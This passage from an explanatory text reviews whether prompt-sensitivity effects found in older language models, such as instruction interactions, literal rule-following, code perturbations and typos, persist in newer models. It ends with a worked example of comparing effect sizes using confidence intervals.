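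The interaction between instructions also did not carry over to newer models. Unlike GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the two GPT-4.1 models in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment did slightly better than forecast on average. The researchers attribute this to training that made the newer models better at following instructions. But those models solved 87% to 90% of the problems at baseline, so separate instructions had little room to produce gains that could cancel out when combined.

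An edit that helps one model can harm a later one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a prompt on school mathematics problems that told the model to use only the information given and no outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with these rules and 93 with a simple request to think step by step. GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 problems with the rules and 96.4% with the simple request. Khan attributes the reversal to the newer model taking the rules too literally. GPT-5's loss was about 31 problems, but GPT-4o's gain was only four, which could easily be chance.

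Other effects persist at least partly in newer models. *TREAT*, a 2025 framework for testing code models, found that altering code without changing its meaning reduced the performance of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by no more than about 3% on average, less than for models without built-in reasoning. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that padding the prompt did little harm to Claude Opus 4.5, but changing words or adding context harmed it about as much as openly available models. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026), typos and similar noise lowered the HumanEval scores of GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in most cases. The unsafe neighbouring code in Sun and colleagues' experiment still affected the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

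To find out whether a cause still matters in a new model, a researcher has to rerun the original, edited and placebo prompts on that model. A significant effect in the old model and a non-significant one in the new model don't by themselves show that the effect changed. Suppose a phrase raises the failure rate by 10 points in the old model, with a 95% interval of 2 to 18, and by 5 points in the new one, with an interval of −3 to 13. The 95% interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −6 to 16 points, so the new model may be just as sensitive to the phrase as the old one.
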